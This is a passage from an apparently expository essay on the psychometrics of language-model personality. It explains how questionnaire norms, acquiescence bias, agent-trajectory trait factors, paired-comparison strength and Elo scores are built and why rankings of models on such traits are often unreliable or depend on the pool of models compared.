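A single extreme model can also increase the standard deviation used to score all the others. On verbosity, GPT-5.4 Nano is 3.72 standard deviations below the mean. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 35% smaller, and Gemma's z-score would rise from 1.53 to 2.13 with no change in Gemma's answers.

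The scoring key raises a more serious problem. Contreras wrote about half of the 240 statements in reverse, partly so that a habit of agreeing would cancel out, but the selection of statements removed that balance. Disagreeing raises the score on all 55 remaining statements for responsiveness and deference, while agreeing raises it on all 45 for the other three traits. A model that rated every statement 4 would therefore score 2 for responsiveness and deference and 4 for guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

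Some of the differences between models may therefore be differences in how readily they agree. The three strongest correlations between the traits fit this explanation: responsiveness goes with low boldness (−0.63), deference with low guardedness (−0.64), and responsiveness with deference (0.43). A habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, because it should also link the other pairs of traits, whose correlations are weak. Contreras acknowledges that agreement bias may inflate the internal consistency of the scales.

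A model's standing also depended on the type of item. When Contreras scored the 60 situations separately, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the matching statements, with an average correlation of −0.07, although both are self-reports on the same intended topics. So a z-score for guardedness describes only guardedness as measured by this kind of statement.

### Self-reported and observed standing

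To compare the self-reports with behavior, Contreras collected five responses from each model to each of 20 everyday requests, such as how many litter boxes two cats need, for a total of 2,500. The 151 human raters judged a sample of 300 responses. For guardedness, they rated how far the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Models received a median of 37 human ratings each, and Contreras standardized their scores within the same pool of 25. Three language models also rated the full set of responses, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

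| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings can explain only part of the low average for self-report. Contreras estimated from the consistency of those ratings that a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. The raters and the AI judges also agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so the models differed visibly on a trait the questionnaire could have measured. The questionnaire did better on verbosity, but self-reports were still almost unrelated to the number of words the models wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

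Claude Opus 4.6, like Llama 4 Maverick, has a self-reported guardedness score that disagrees with the human ratings. Its self-reported z-score is −1.98, the second lowest in the pool, while its z-score from the human ratings is 0.27. Both models' human scores have a standard error of about 0.57. Maverick's human score is 1.92, so it was very probably more guarded than the average model. Opus could have been on either side of the average, but it is unlikely to have been anywhere near two standard deviations below.

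For one trait, responsiveness, the models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models this difference is only suggestive, but a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges could have concluded that it measured responsiveness well.

### Traits derived from records of work

A scale can also be built without questions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, started from 345,667 trajectories published by others. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, messages and tool use during a task. The trajectories came from 21 benchmarks, which the researchers sorted into twelve kinds of task, including software engineering, office work and customer dialogue.

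The researchers excluded most of the collection before the analysis. They removed runs by specially fine-tuned models, very short runs, and models that appeared in only one kind of task. They then kept at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it its tools). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

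They described each trajectory with 318 features. For the 211 functional features, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These features record, for example, what share of the activity was planning and how often planning followed an evaluation. The other 107 are linguistic features from LIWC-22, a program that mostly counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and negation.

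Different models had done different tasks in different harnesses, so their averages weren't yet comparable. Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier, plans in 40% of its steps in harness A, and Alder, another invented model, plans in 25% of its steps in harness B. A third model plans in 35% of its steps in A and 22% in B, so harness A seems to add about 13 percentage points. Larch would then plan in about 27% of its steps in B, which reduces its lead over Alder from 15 points to about 2.

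Zhao and colleagues made this adjustment for all tasks and harnesses at once, with the following equation for each feature:

feature value = overall level + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and kept the rest. The method needs models that have run in several settings, so they discarded any harness that had tested only one model. It also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If harness A made Larch plan more but had no effect on Alder, the adjustment would misplace both models.

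A feature then had to pass three tests. It had to give similar values in random halves of a model's runs on one kind of task, and 179 of the 318 features did. It also had to rank the models in a similar order across kinds of task, which left 118. Finally, at least a tenth of its variation had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. That left 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic.

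A habit that every model shares to the same degree can't pass the last test, however common or harmful the habit is. If all 80 models ignored warnings equally often, ignoring warnings would not appear among the traits. Contreras's factor analysis has the same limitation, because it also depends on differences between models. These scales describe how the models in a pool differ, which may leave out much of what they are like.

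A factor analysis of the functional features gave two factors, and a separate analysis of the linguistic features gave four. The researchers named the factors afterwards and gave each model a z-score on every factor.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Two highest | Two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98), Kimi K3 (1.72) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65), o4-mini (−1.75) |
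| Deliberate | analyzes what it has observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22), Llama 3.1 70B (3.13) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.53), GPT-5 Nano (−1.51) |
| Talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o (3.17), Llama 3.1 405B (2.87) | GPT-5 Codex (−1.86), GPT-5.1 Codex (−1.50) |
| Responsible | uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (4.33), GPT-4o (3.23) | Qwen3.6 27B (−1.54), Qwen3.7 Plus (−1.48) |
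| Energetic | narrates its checking, with positive interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (1.92), MiniMax M2.1 (1.66) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−2.22), Kimi K3 (−1.97) |
| Absolutist | uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18), DeepSeek V3.2 (3.49) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−1.85), MiniMax M2.1 (−1.50) |

The names imply more than the features measure. A high "responsible" score means that a model writes as if it were working alongside the reader. The score doesn't measure whether the model takes care or follows its instructions. "Talkative" describes the form of a model's sentences, not how much it writes. Someone choosing an agent by these names could easily pick the wrong one.

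The two functional factors also rest on doubtful labels. The researchers compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with a human annotator's on 56 steps. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Averaging over hundreds of runs reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of systematic ones. If the labeling model detected planning more readily in one developer's style of writing, that developer's models would seem to plan more than they do.

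The published table also provides an accidental check on the scores, because two of its 78 rows appear to be the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, under a short name and a dated name. Its planful scores differ modestly, at −0.69 and −0.03, but its absolutist scores are 2.38 and −0.66, which would rank it fourth or 65th. The two sets of runs may have used different settings, but a user who looked up how absolutist this model is would get opposite answers. Absolutist was also the least stable factor when the researchers repeated the analysis with one kind of task left out, while the planful and deliberate factors came back almost unchanged every time.

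Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with models' self-reported Big Five scores and found hardly any connection. The average absolute correlation was 0.11. Extraversion and the energetic factor, which should go together, correlated at 0.07. This agrees with Contreras's result, even though Zhao and colleagues measured behavior from agents' work records and Contreras used people's ratings of chatbot responses.

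More planful models tended to succeed more often at their tasks (0.38), and several factors varied with the models' release dates.

### Comparing responses in pairs

Judging which of two answers is friendlier is often easier than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent over thousands of answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of software tools based on this idea. The tools take a collection of prompts, each with two responses, usually from different models. For each trait, an AI annotator picks the response that shows more of it, or decides that both or neither show it. To measure one model's personality, the software uses only the pairs in which exactly one response comes from that model.

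The resulting measure, which they call strength, combines two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator chose one response over the other. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotator's choices agree with always choosing the target model, beyond the half that chance would produce:

kappa = (share of choices that go to the model − 0.5) / 0.5

strength = kappa × relevance

Suppose Larch appears in 1,000 pairs and the annotator finds a difference in verbosity in 800 of them. If the annotator judges Larch's response more verbose in 600 of those 800 (75%), kappa is 0.5, relevance is 0.8 and strength is 0.4. A strength of 1 would mean that Larch was more verbose in every pair, and −1 that it was less verbose in every pair.

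This method has no separate norming step, because every judgment already compares two models. The result still depends on the pool. If wordier opponents replaced the old ones and the annotator picked Larch in only 30% of the 800 cases, Larch's strength would fall to −0.32 without any change in its responses. Two models' strengths are therefore comparable only if they faced similar opponents on similar prompts. Strength also doesn't reflect the size of each difference, so a response that is slightly longer can count as much as one that is three times as long.

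The same calculation can show what people prefer if human choices replace the target model's. Findeis and colleagues applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Voters tended to prefer answers with more structured formatting (strength 0.17) and more verbose answers (0.16), and to prefer concise ones less (−0.09). These values describe voters' preferences and don't place any model on a scale.

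### Elo ratings within one model

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another way to turn paired comparisons into numbers. On Elo's usual scale, the chance that competitor A beats competitor B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A competitor rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it. If the competitors are models and a judge decides which response is funnier, the ratings rank the models by humor. A tester can also make traits compete within one model. The tester might let the model choose between a humorous and a formal manner, record which one appears in its response, and repeat this with many pairs of traits.

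Suppose this gives Larch ratings of 1,100 for humor, 1,000 for formality and 900 for brevity, while Alder gets 1,000 for humor, 1,100 for formality and 900 for brevity. When it has to choose between humor and formality, Larch is more likely to choose humor and Alder is more likely to choose formality. The ratings don't show which model is funnier, because they compare each model's traits only with that model's other traits. On the same set of ordinary requests, Alder might joke in 20 replies out of 100 and Larch in five, even though Alder has the lower humor rating.

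Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a person's traits with that person's other traits. The ratings have a fixed average within each model, so one trait can rise only if another falls, and no model can score high on every trait. Converting Alder's humor rating to a z-score among many models' humor ratings would show how highly Alder prioritizes humor compared with other models. To find out which model jokes most, the tester would have to give them all the same requests and count the jokes.

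## Do the models differ enough to be ranked?

A ranking of models is informative only if their scores differ mainly because the models themselves differ. Even if all the models were equally funny, a count of their jokes would put one first and another last, because the counts would differ by chance.

### Between-model variance

When a tester gives several models the same test many times, the scores vary for two reasons. The models differ from one another, and each model's own results differ from run to run. The first source is the between-model variance. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses it as a share of the total:

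ICC = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

Suppose the models' long-run averages have an SD of 0.1, while a single model's runs have an SD of 0.3. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10, so 90% of the variance is between runs of the same model.

A low ICC doesn't rule out a ranking, because averaging over many runs reduces the noise. For averages over n runs, the share of variation that comes from real differences between models is called the reliability:

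reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.10, the reliability is 0.10 for one run, 0.77 for 30 runs and 0.97 for 300. If the ICC is zero, the reliability stays at zero regardless of the number of runs.

Standardized scores hide all of this, because T-scores give the reference set an SD of 10 however small the raw spread is. If a pool's SD is 0.05 on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.1 between two models becomes 20 T-points.

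The same thing happens when there are no real differences. If ten equally cautious models each answer twenty statements once, with random variation of 0.6 points in each rating, their average scores will have an SD of about 0.6/√20 = 0.13 by chance. The lowest T-score in such a pool is typically about 35 and the highest about 65, much as in the table of ten models that included Larch. A reader can't tell the two situations apart without the raw SD and some measure of reliability.

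### Small differences on the Big Five

The largest test of whether Big Five scores distinguish models is *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first checked five questionnaires for content validity, meaning how well the statements suit what they are meant to measure. The original statements, written for people, fell short, but statements adapted for language models could reach an acceptable level. The researchers then gave the best of the questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

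How much this harms a ranking depends on where the other 97% comes from. Some of it may come from the statements, since every model might agree more with "I finish what I start" than with "I love large parties". That variation affects all the models equally, so it doesn't change their order. Variation between runs does change the order, but a tester can average it out. If it made up the whole 97%, the reliability would be 0.03 for one run and 0.76 for the average of a hundred. Variation in how particular models react to particular statements is harder to deal with, because the order then depends on which statements the questionnaire includes.

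Even if the models' order were perfectly stable, their averages would still be close together. A 3% share of the variance means the SD of the models' averages is about a sixth of the SD of all the scores (√0.03 = 0.17).

Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits were so strongly correlated, at 0.92 or higher, that they effectively formed one. Two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so ranking models on all four traits would add little to ranking them on one. Comparisons of base and tuned models suggested that training a model as an assistant moves its scores toward socially desirable traits. This may partly explain the correlations, since a model with more of this training would look better on several traits at once.

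### How much of the difference is response bias?

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) examined what the differences between models consist of. The researchers gave the 300-statement IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models, one statement per conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

The method relies on statements scored in opposite directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement raises the trait score, as "I worry about things" does for neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed one, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas a respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr et al.) had already found this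 pattern in models, which often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

Meyer and colleagues describe each rating with an equation:

rating = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and b is its response bias. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise and leaves a forward average F and a reverse average R:

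F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The bias has the same sign in both lines, and the trait has opposite signs. Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose all twenty statements in Larch's caution questionnaire describe cautious conduct, and a tester adds twenty that describe careless conduct, such as "I act first and check later". The midpoint is 3. Larch and Alder, the other invented model, answer both sets:

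| | Larch | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of cautious statements (F) | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Average rating of careless statements (R) | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Trait estimate, 3 + (F − R)/2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Bias estimate, (F + R)/2 − 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Larch scored higher on caution than Alder on the original questionnaire. But Larch also agreed, on average, with the careless statements, and it scores lower than Alder after a correction for its tendency to agree.

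The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation ρ between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. Under the equation above, the share of the variation between respondents that is due to bias is

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which means response bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

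Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement, but without them the correlations still ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of 78–87%. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, and this difference spreads them out.

A bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because the bias is large or because the trait differences are small. Both seem to be true here. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which fits the narrow spread Zierahn and colleagues found.

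The bias share also depends on which models are in the pool. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and half of those had no more than about 7.5 billion. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Over a wider set of tests, the proprietary models' average bias was about half that of the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48), and on agreeableness and conscientiousness it was no larger than the median person's. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but ten models are too few for a good estimate. In a reference set of only leading assistants, the bias share might well be lower than 81%.

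The remaining 10–19% isn't necessarily personality either. A model that always gives the socially desirable answer will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so the equation counts this habit as part of the trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of a similar problem in eight open-weight models. The questionnaires' wording made it easy for the models to recognize which trait each item measured. When the researchers rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently.

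### Why the choice of statements can change the order

To score a reverse-keyed statement, a tester subtracts the rating from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait. A score based on forward-keyed statements alone is then θ + b, and one based on reverse-keyed statements alone is θ − b. If a share p of the statements is reverse-keyed,

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels only when half the statements are reversed. For Larch and Alder, the result depends on the mix:

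| Reversed statements out of 20 | Larch | Alder | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.90 | 3.60 | Larch |
| 4 | 3.66 | 3.64 | Larch |
| 5 | 3.60 | 3.65 | Alder |
| 10 | 3.30 | 3.70 | Alder |
| 20 | 2.70 | 3.80 | Alder |

Replacing one statement in twenty is enough to reverse the order. Two models keep the same order on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements only if they differ more in the trait than in the bias. Larch and Alder differ by 0.4 in the trait and 0.7 in the bias. When bias makes up most of the variation in a pool, many pairs will also differ more in the bias than in the trait.

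Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, doesn't reveal whether a model is simply agreeing with everything. It measures how closely the answers to a scale's statements rise and fall together, and test makers often take a value above 0.7 or 0.8 as a good sign. But a model that agrees with everything also gives consistent answers if all the statements are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the score. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including 24 that measure people's attitudes to risk. Where all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Where forward-keyed and reversed items were balanced, the models' answers were almost unrelated, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. The correlation between a test's share of reversed items and its internal consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

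Simple choice tasks can also mislead, because a model that picks the riskier option in a gambling task may be choosing it for its label. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for only 15.8%. If the risky gamble is always option A, this preference will make the model look bold. The tester can avoid the problem by asking each question twice with the options swapped, which serves the same purpose as reverse-keyed statements.

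### Do better measures separate the models?

Both large studies used questionnaires from human psychology, so their results may show only that these are the wrong instruments. This objection is stronger against Meyer and colleagues, who kept the original wording, including items such as "I like to go to parties" that make little sense for a chatbot. Zierahn and colleagues had considered adapted statements and chosen the questionnaire with the best content validity, so the objection applies less to their study.

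A questionnaire's human origin may also matter less than how vague its items are. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), 11 models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior, which also comes from human psychology. The second questionnaire asks about intentions in one specific task, such as how carefully the model intends to flip cards in a card game. When this intention questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, its scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For the best Big Five traits, the correlation was only 0.06 or 0.07. However, these correlations compare the same model under about 54 different settings, so they don't show that either questionnaire can rank different models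 correctly.

Other researchers have gone outside personality questionnaires altogether. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is, with five repetitions. They divided the variance in the ratings into four parts:

- consensus, the part that all the models share
- bias, a model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings overall
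- idiosyncrasy, a model's own reactions to particular words
- noise, the variation between repetitions.

On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, with idiosyncrasy ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the scale. In simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, its estimated share never reached 0.033%. The models therefore differ in ways that response bias and noise can't explain.

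But these differences don't provide a ranking. If Larch rates "storm" 7 for excitement and "wedding" 5, while Alder does the reverse, the two models react differently but both average 6. A ranking on excitement would use the models' overall averages, and Kriegmair and Wulff count differences in those averages as bias. Because they have no reverse-keyed scale, they can't distinguish a model that finds words more exciting from one that tends to give high numbers.

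Models are also easy to recognize from their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. Kriegmair and Wulff report that the classifiers were 97% accurate and relied mostly on surface style, such as favorite phrases and formatting. A model that opens every answer with "Certainly!" is easy to identify, but a reader can't tell from that habit how cautious the model is.

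The best evidence that models can be ranked comes from the work records that Zhao and colleagues analyzed. The 79 features they kept have ICCs between 0.10 and 0.49, with the highest for how often a model uses the word "we". Models averaged roughly 350 runs each, so even an ICC of 0.10 gives a reliability of about 0.97.

Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if its ICC was at least 0.10, so the remaining features were bound to separate the models. Chance can't have produced the separation, because if the models had been identical and their runs independent, nearly all the estimated ICCs would have been within a few thousandths of zero. The models differ reliably in the quarter of the 318 candidate features that the researchers kept, but most of the candidates had ICCs near zero, so the result doesn't generalize to most of what models do.

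Some of those features might not pass the selection with a different pool of models. Ten of the 31 features that describe the agents' actions have ICCs of only 0.10 or 0.11. The researchers repeated the selection twelve times, leaving out one kind of task each time, and 18 of the 31 action features and 38 of the 48 language features passed every time. They never left out any models, so a stricter test would be to choose the features using half of the models and measure the ICCs in the other half.

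Even if the order is reliable, the differences may not be obvious in everyday use. Suppose two models are one between-model SD apart on a feature with an ICC of 0.10, and scores are normally distributed. If each does one job, the higher-ranked model will show more of the feature only about 59% of the time. For the use of "we", the figure is about 76%. A company that runs thousands of jobs may care about such a difference, but a person who uses an assistant twice a week may never notice it.

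### How certain is a rank?

Even when a pool contains real differences, the rank of any one model can be very uncertain. In the earlier table of ten models, Larch ranked eighth with a score of 3.9. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.12, meaning it would typically change by about that much if the tester repeated the whole measurement. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 0.12 × √2 = 0.17. By the usual 95% rule, two scores must differ by more than 1.96 × 0.17 = 0.33 before the tester can tell them apart.

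Three models, at 4.3, 4.4 and 4.6, are clearly above Larch, and none is clearly below it, so Larch could rank anywhere from fourth to tenth. The standard errors imply a reliability of about 0.83, so this pool isn't particularly noisy.

Ties between models that can't be told apart don't form neat groups. Larch can't be distinguished from the model at 4.2, and that model can't be distinguished from the model at 4.4, but Larch and the model at 4.4 do differ. Giving each model a range of possible ranks avoids this problem.

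Comparing every model with every other also makes false alarms more likely. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the 95% rule allows a false alarm in about one comparison in twenty. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations.

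The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of pairs. This lowered the rate of false findings in the simulation to 4%. For the ten models in the table, the correction raises the gap needed to distinguish two models from 0.33 to 0.55. Only 8 of the 45 pairs can then be distinguished, down from 19, and Larch could rank anywhere from second to tenth.

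Real scores can be just as hard to separate. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions, where their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it. One of those three was no longer significant under a slightly different but equally defensible analysis. Personality scores need the same correction, and a pool of 25 models has 300 pairs.

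Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if the result is significant. The models should also answer the same questions, so that differences in question difficulty largely cancel out of the comparison. In the exam data, this reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013.

These calculations cover uncertainty within only one test procedure. Shao and colleagues repeated their questionnaires after rewording the prompt but keeping its meaning and answer options. GPT-5.4's scores changed relatively little, while some other models' scores shifted more, or shifted differently in English and Chinese. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues that ranked nine models on emotions and Big Five traits in five settings. Agreement between the five rankings, on a scale where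 1 is perfect, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 by trait. That average corresponds to a typical rank correlation of about 0.58 between two settings. Models near the top in one setting therefore tended to rank fairly high in the others, but their exact places changed.

Repeating the same test many times does little about this, and it doesn't add models to the reference set. Suppose the true scores of 25 models have an SD of 0.3, and repeated runs of each model also have an SD of 0.3. With one run per model, the standard error of the set's mean is 0.085. Thirty runs per model reduce it to 0.061, and more runs can't bring it below 0.060 because there are still only 25 models. A tester who treated the 750 results as 750 separate models would calculate a standard error of 0.015 and be far too confident about models outside the set.

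Contreras ran every item 30 times but avoided this mistake by weighting the runs so that each model counted once in the factor analysis. Even when the tester accounts for repeated runs, a small pool of models can raise the false-alarm rate. According to Didenko and colleagues, standard tests designed for a 5% rate can have a rate of 8–12% with only 11 to 20 models.

More runs make each tested model's own score more precise, but the gains soon become small. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repetition to twenty raised a coefficient similar to reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. A tester with a fixed budget will often learn more by using more varied questions and prompts.

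## Which models belong in the reference set

Norms describe only models like the ones tested, however precisely the tester measured those models. The tester therefore has to decide which population the norms should represent, and what counts as one member of it, before choosing models to test.

### Four target populations

A reference set could represent every model ever released, the models available now, the most widely used models, or only the most capable ("frontier") models. The choice changes the meaning of the caution score for Larch, the invented model.

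| Target population | What Larch's score tells the reader |
|---|---|
| All models ever released | whether Larch is cautious for a language model |
| Models on offer now | whether Larch is more cautious than the alternatives a buyer could choose |
| Most-used models | whether Larch is more cautious than the assistants people are used to |
| Frontier models | whether Larch is more cautious than models with similar abilities |

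The answers can differ a good deal for a real model. Zhao and colleagues published scores for 78 entries, from 2024 models such as GPT-4o to much newer ones. On their planful factor (how consistently an agent states its next move), GPT-5.6 Sol has a z-score of 0.86, or a T-score of 58.6. It ranks 20th, with a percentile rank of 75.

A user may want to compare GPT-5.6 Sol only with other companies' leading models. A crude way to find these is to take the highest-numbered model from each of the eleven developers in the table (V4 Pro for DeepSeek). GPT-5.6 Sol comes eighth of these eleven. Its percentile rank falls to 32 and its T-score to 50.4. The T-score stays near 50 only because two very low scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, pull the mean down. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore fairly planful compared with models from the last few years, but not compared with its closest rivals.

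Each population also needs a boundary. "Every model ever released" would include thousands of versions that hobbyists and researchers have adapted for one narrow task. Zhao and colleagues excluded these versions and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They removed 63,485 of their 345,667 agent records because the models fell outside their target population.

Whether a model is "on offer now" depends on the date and on what counts as an offer. Anthropic has listed Claude Opus 4.5 as active but "legacy", with retirement no earlier than November 24, 2026. A buyer could still choose a model with that status, but a list of each company's current models would omit it. Limiting the reference set to frontier models requires a test of ability and a cutoff, and a strict cutoff may leave only a few models.

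### What counts as one model

Meyer and colleagues call it an open question what a "model individual" is, but they counted different sizes of one model, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system. A workable rule based on this is to count each set of trained weights as one member, however it is run.

The rule doesn't guarantee that two members will behave differently. The table shows the average gap across all six factors between some closely related entries in Zhao and colleagues' scores. If the scores were normally distributed, two entries picked at random would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average.

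| Pair of entries | Average gap (SDs) | Largest gap (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0.17 | 0.48, deliberate |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano | 0.32 | 0.55, deliberate |
| Llama 3.1 405B and 70B | 0.57 | 1.17, deliberate |
| Claude Opus 4.5, under two names | 0.96 | 3.04, absolutist |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | 1.39 | 2.66, responsible |

The three sizes of GPT-5 are close to duplicates on these factors, while the two snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ more than a random pair of models would. A tester who kept one entry per product name would wrongly merge the two Sonnet snapshots and keep all three GPT-5 sizes, which have separate names.

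The fourth row appears to compare Opus 4.5 with itself, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these gaps. Microsoft's catalog entry *claude-opus-4-5* gives the model's version as 20251101, the date in the longer of the two names. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the short names of models from before the Claude 4.6 generation point to another model ID. Zhao and colleagues tried to merge such aliases but seem to have missed this pair, so Opus 4.5 counts twice in their norms. Most of its gap comes from the unstable absolutist factor. Without that factor, the average gap is 0.54 for Opus 4.5 and 1.45 for the Sonnet snapshots, so the Sonnet gap probably does reflect a change in the model.

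A model's short name, or alias, can also come to refer to a different model. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explains that its aliases move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of a release. A tester who used an alias for a month could therefore collect some answers from one model and the rest from its successor. Recording the full model ID avoids this. For Claude models from the 4.6 generation on, the full ID has no date but still refers to one fixed snapshot.

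Reasoning settings are a harder case because many models let the user or developer adjust how much they work through a problem before answering. Meyer and colleagues gave the proprietary models the personality questionnaire with and without reasoning. They note that xAI has separate IDs for Grok's two modes. Counting IDs would therefore give Grok two places in the pool, but only one to a model with a single ID and an adjustable setting. If every setting counted, a model with five levels of effort would have five times the influence of a model with one. It seems better to include each model once, at its default setting, and to publish scores at other settings without adding them to the norms. The norms would then strictly apply only to models at their default settings.

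System prompts, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation, raise a similar problem, and so do personas. Suppose the models' average scores on a trait have an SD of 3, while each model's scores vary across personas with an SD of 8. If the members of the reference set are models, a model whose average is 6 points above the mean has a T-score of 70. If every combination of model and persona is a member, the SD becomes √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5 and the same model has a T-score of 57, which looks ordinary only because the norms now include how much models change when asked to play a part.

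Meyer and colleagues argue that a deployed model's default behavior matters most for how it is used, which is a good reason to leave personas out of norms about models. But a school comparing tutoring products may find that three of them run on the same model with different instructions. All three belong in the reference set because the school's target population is products.

Testers can get answers from the same model weights through different services. Contreras collected about 80% of DeepSeek R1's answers from DeepSeek's own service and 20% from Microsoft's Azure, because Azure limited the number of requests, and combined them as one model's answers. Safety filters blocked a few answers from xAI's and Xiaomi's models. A filter may be part of the service rather than the model, so a reference set of products should include its effects, but a reference set of models should exclude them where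 possible.

### Who gets in under three entry rules

Few testers start from a complete list of their target population. Three of the studies already discussed used very different rules to select their pools.

| | Entry rule | Models | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | nearly every tuned open-weight model from 1 to 70 billion parameters on the Hugging Face platform, plus ten proprietary models | 56 | GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 405B, all base models |
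| Contreras | a deliberate spread over developers, countries, levels of ability and designs | 25 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Zhao and colleagues | at least ten usable public agent records in each of two or more kinds of task | 80 | all models from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft |

Meyer and colleagues' rule for open models is the easiest to repeat, because anyone can apply the same conditions to the same platform and check the list. The models had to be transformers, the most common design, and their weights had to be public so that the researchers could run them and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. The list includes nearly every model that meets these conditions, but few users would choose that group for comparison. It counts an obscure model with one billion parameters the same as a popular one with 70 billion, and it excludes larger open models.

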